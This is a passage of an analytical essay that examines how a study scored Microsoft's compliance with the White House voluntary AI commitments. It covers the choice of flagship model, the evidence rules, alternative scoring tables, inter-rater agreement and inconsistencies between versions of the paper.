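Phi-4 may not have fallen within the July commitments, which covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". If "current" refers to the time of a model's release, Phi-4 clearly didn't qualify, because OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already out. If it refers to July 2023, Phi-4 has to be compared with GPT-4, and the answer is less clear, since a good small model from late 2024 could match much larger models from 2023 on some tests. Phi-4 fits the September wording better, because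 a model only had to surpass its developer's previous best, but Microsoft had signed in July.

The researchers gave Palantir all three points for model weight security by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. If they had treated Microsoft the same way, it would have gained the point for insider threat detection and tied with Google on 23. That would have been generous to a company that trains its own models and offers OpenAI's through Azure, but the July wording allows it.

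Phi-4 is also an odd model for judging weight security, because the third commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights and Microsoft later made Phi-4's weights public. OpenAI's models on Azure were probably a more important test of Microsoft's security, but the study cannot score a company on another developer's model.

Most of Microsoft's other points are unrelated to Phi-4. The bounty covered Copilot, the provenance evidence came from image and speech services, and the points for safety research and privacy came from Azure tools. So the total doesn't describe how Microsoft handled any one model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments may also cover models other than the flagships.

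The choice of flagship also affects the comparison with Google. The study used Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship, although Google had released newer Gemini models by the end of 2024.

### What Microsoft chose to publish

The authors counted only companies' own disclosures, so Microsoft could lose points for not disclosing something, but not because of outside evidence against it. Even if a government inquiry had found that Microsoft left model weights exposed, the company would still have received its point for security controls, because the authors based that point on a statement in Microsoft's 2023 update.

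The authors argue that the rule is fair because each company decides what to publish and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They recognise that a company might lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company. But at least one company met each of the weight security indicators, which they take as a sign that the others could disclose more without harm.

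That argument works for insider threat detection, as Anthropic's point shows. It is weaker for points that require more detail, such as a description of what outside red-teamers did.

The researchers did not accept every claim the companies made. Meta had presented its public material about models as information sharing, but they rejected this because the criterion required non-public information. Salesforce had cited its bug bounty, but they gave it no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. In both cases, they were checking whether the claim met the criterion, not whether the company had done what it claimed.

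The rule also rewards companies whose documents are easy to find. The researchers reviewed hundreds of documents but acknowledged that they had not found everything, partly because companies take pages down or bury them several layers deep. They named eight companies that had published material about how they were meeting the commitments: the six highest scorers, plus Inflection and Salesforce.

Six of Microsoft's points came from its 2023 update. Publishing a document like this can raise a company's score even if nothing else changes. The document may also reflect work the company did, since a company that has done more has more to write about.

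### Other ways of adding up the points

Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no scoring can leave out valuable information, and they released their data so that others could calculate different scores. The table shows how the top four companies fare under some simple alternatives.

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Microsoft's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators count equally, as published | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 4th |
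| All eight commitments count equally | 85.0% | 77.1% | 72.2% | 73.5% | 3rd |
| Without the four provenance indicators | 80.8% | 76.9% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 4th |
| The two bounty indicators become one | 82.8% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 72.4% | 4th |
| Without the seven indicators that at least 14 companies met | 78.3% | 73.9% | 69.6% | 65.2% | 4th |

The third row removes a commitment that many companies scored on by default, leaving Microsoft with 18 of 26 points. The fourth gives full credit for either kind of bounty, because the White House offered them as alternatives. Under that change Microsoft loses a point and Google doesn't, which widens the gap between them to two points.

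Microsoft's rank barely changes, but its percentage ranges from 65% to 74%. Even apart from the question of evidence, 73.3% may not be a good estimate of the share of its promises that Microsoft kept, because the figure depends heavily on how many easy indicators the list includes.

Microsoft met the seven easiest indicators. It met none of the five that at most three companies met: sharing information with government, insider threat detection, full red-teaming coverage, empowering trust and safety teams, and public understanding of AI. On the other 18 indicators, it earned 15 points, the same as Google, one more than Anthropic and one fewer than OpenAI. Most of the gap between Microsoft and the three companies above it therefore comes from those five indicators.

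Small changes to Microsoft's original score would affect some comparisons more than others. One more point would tie it with Google. One point fewer would still leave it fourth, and two fewer would tie it with Amazon and Meta.

Microsoft's result also looks less impressive when compared only with the companies that signed in July 2023. It came fourth of 16 overall, but also fourth of the seven in the July group, which puts it in the middle. Those seven averaged 69.0%, pulled down by Inflection's 36.7%, while the companies that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The study suggests that the first group's business practices may already have fitted the commitments better. If so, the July group is the fairer comparison for Microsoft.

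### How often the scorers agreed

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, which the authors call "substantial agreement". But two people who handed out points at random would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The calculation needs the rate at which each scorer initially gave points. As an approximation, suppose that both gave them at the final average rate of 53.3%. They would both award a point by chance in 0.533² = 28.4% of cases and both withhold it in 0.467² = 21.8%, so they would agree by chance about 50.2% of the time. This gives:

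κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a commonly used scale, 0.51 counts as moderate, and "substantial" begins above 0.6. If one scorer was more generous, giving points 60% of the time compared with the other's 45%, kappa would still be about 0.52.

Some of the agreement between scorers was probably easy, because many of the 64 provenance scores were automatic when the company being scored made no audio or images. If the scorers agreed on all 64, they agreed on 299 of the remaining 416, or 72%.

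The scorers disagreed on 117 decisions, an average of about seven per company. They settled these cases by discussion, which should have made the final scores more reliable than the first ones. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to vague commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published, and discussion can't fully solve either problem. Another careful team could easily have given Microsoft one or two points more or fewer. That is enough to make it uncertain whether Microsoft or Google ranks higher, but only a much larger change would bring Microsoft down to the average.

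### Mistakes between versions

If the 83.3% in the text of the September revision is left over from an earlier round of scoring, Microsoft lost three points before publication. Anthropic and Google seem to have lost one each, since the same passage lists them at 83.3% and 80.0%. The cut-off for evidence was the same in both versions, so the changes probably reflect different judgments about the evidence or corrections of mistakes.

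The averages that readers compare Microsoft with are also inconsistent. Besides the differing means for all companies, the average for model weight security is 17% in the published paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. Across three indicators and 16 companies, these percentages correspond to 8 and 11 points out of 48.

Palantir's three default points account exactly for the difference. In the detailed results of the September revision, Palantir gets all three, or 100%. Yet both versions list it among the eleven companies with 0% and state that no company got full marks. Microsoft ties for first place on weight security if Palantir's score is 0%, but if it is 100%, Microsoft comes behind Palantir, which the study does not treat as a frontier developer.

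The evidence for Microsoft's own points contains a smaller discrepancy. In the published paper, Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI and Microsoft both say they created a secure research environment dedicated to model security. In the detailed results, they mention such an environment only for OpenAI. Their justification for Microsoft's score refers to "model-specific security controls".

None of these errors changes the 22 ticks in Microsoft's results, but they suggest that the final numbers were not checked against one another carefully enough for a reader to put much trust in small differences.

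### Other assessments of Microsoft

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review, *Do companies' AI Safety Policies meet government best practice?* (2023), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored companies against the UK government's recommendations. Those recommendations differ from the White House commitments, so a company's score on one list can't confirm its score on the other.

For the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review reporter Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one, and all except Inflection replied. She included comments from outside researchers but did not score the companies. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found investment in safety research and progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on information sharing,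 third-party reporting and public reporting.

The study describes its findings as largely in agreement with Heikkilä's, but Microsoft's scores show nearly the opposite pattern. Microsoft earned 10 of 13 points on the three commitments where Heikkilä found less evidence, and only 1 of 3 on red-teaming. Her findings concerned the companies as a group, so Microsoft could be an exception. The scoring method may also explain some of the difference, since the study accepted forum membership as evidence of information sharing and gave two points for one bounty programme.

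### Commitments that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and publicly verifiable. A precise commitment would state the goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. Many disputes over Microsoft's points come from the lack of such a standard.

The second recommendation is to write commitments for a particular company or for its role in the supply chain. This is especially relevant to Microsoft because it both develops models and sells access to other companies' models. The study cites the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations that reflected the platforms they run.

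To make commitments easier to verify, the study suggests that companies publish a report six months after making one, describing what they did and whether they changed anything because of it. Microsoft's 2023 update included some of this information, but it combined new steps with work that had begun years earlier. The study also praises a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each, but notes that this doesn't show whether the actions are sufficient.

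President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord in September 2026 that goes further on paper. Each company is to work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses its controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Microsoft did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), so it is not among the companies that have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).
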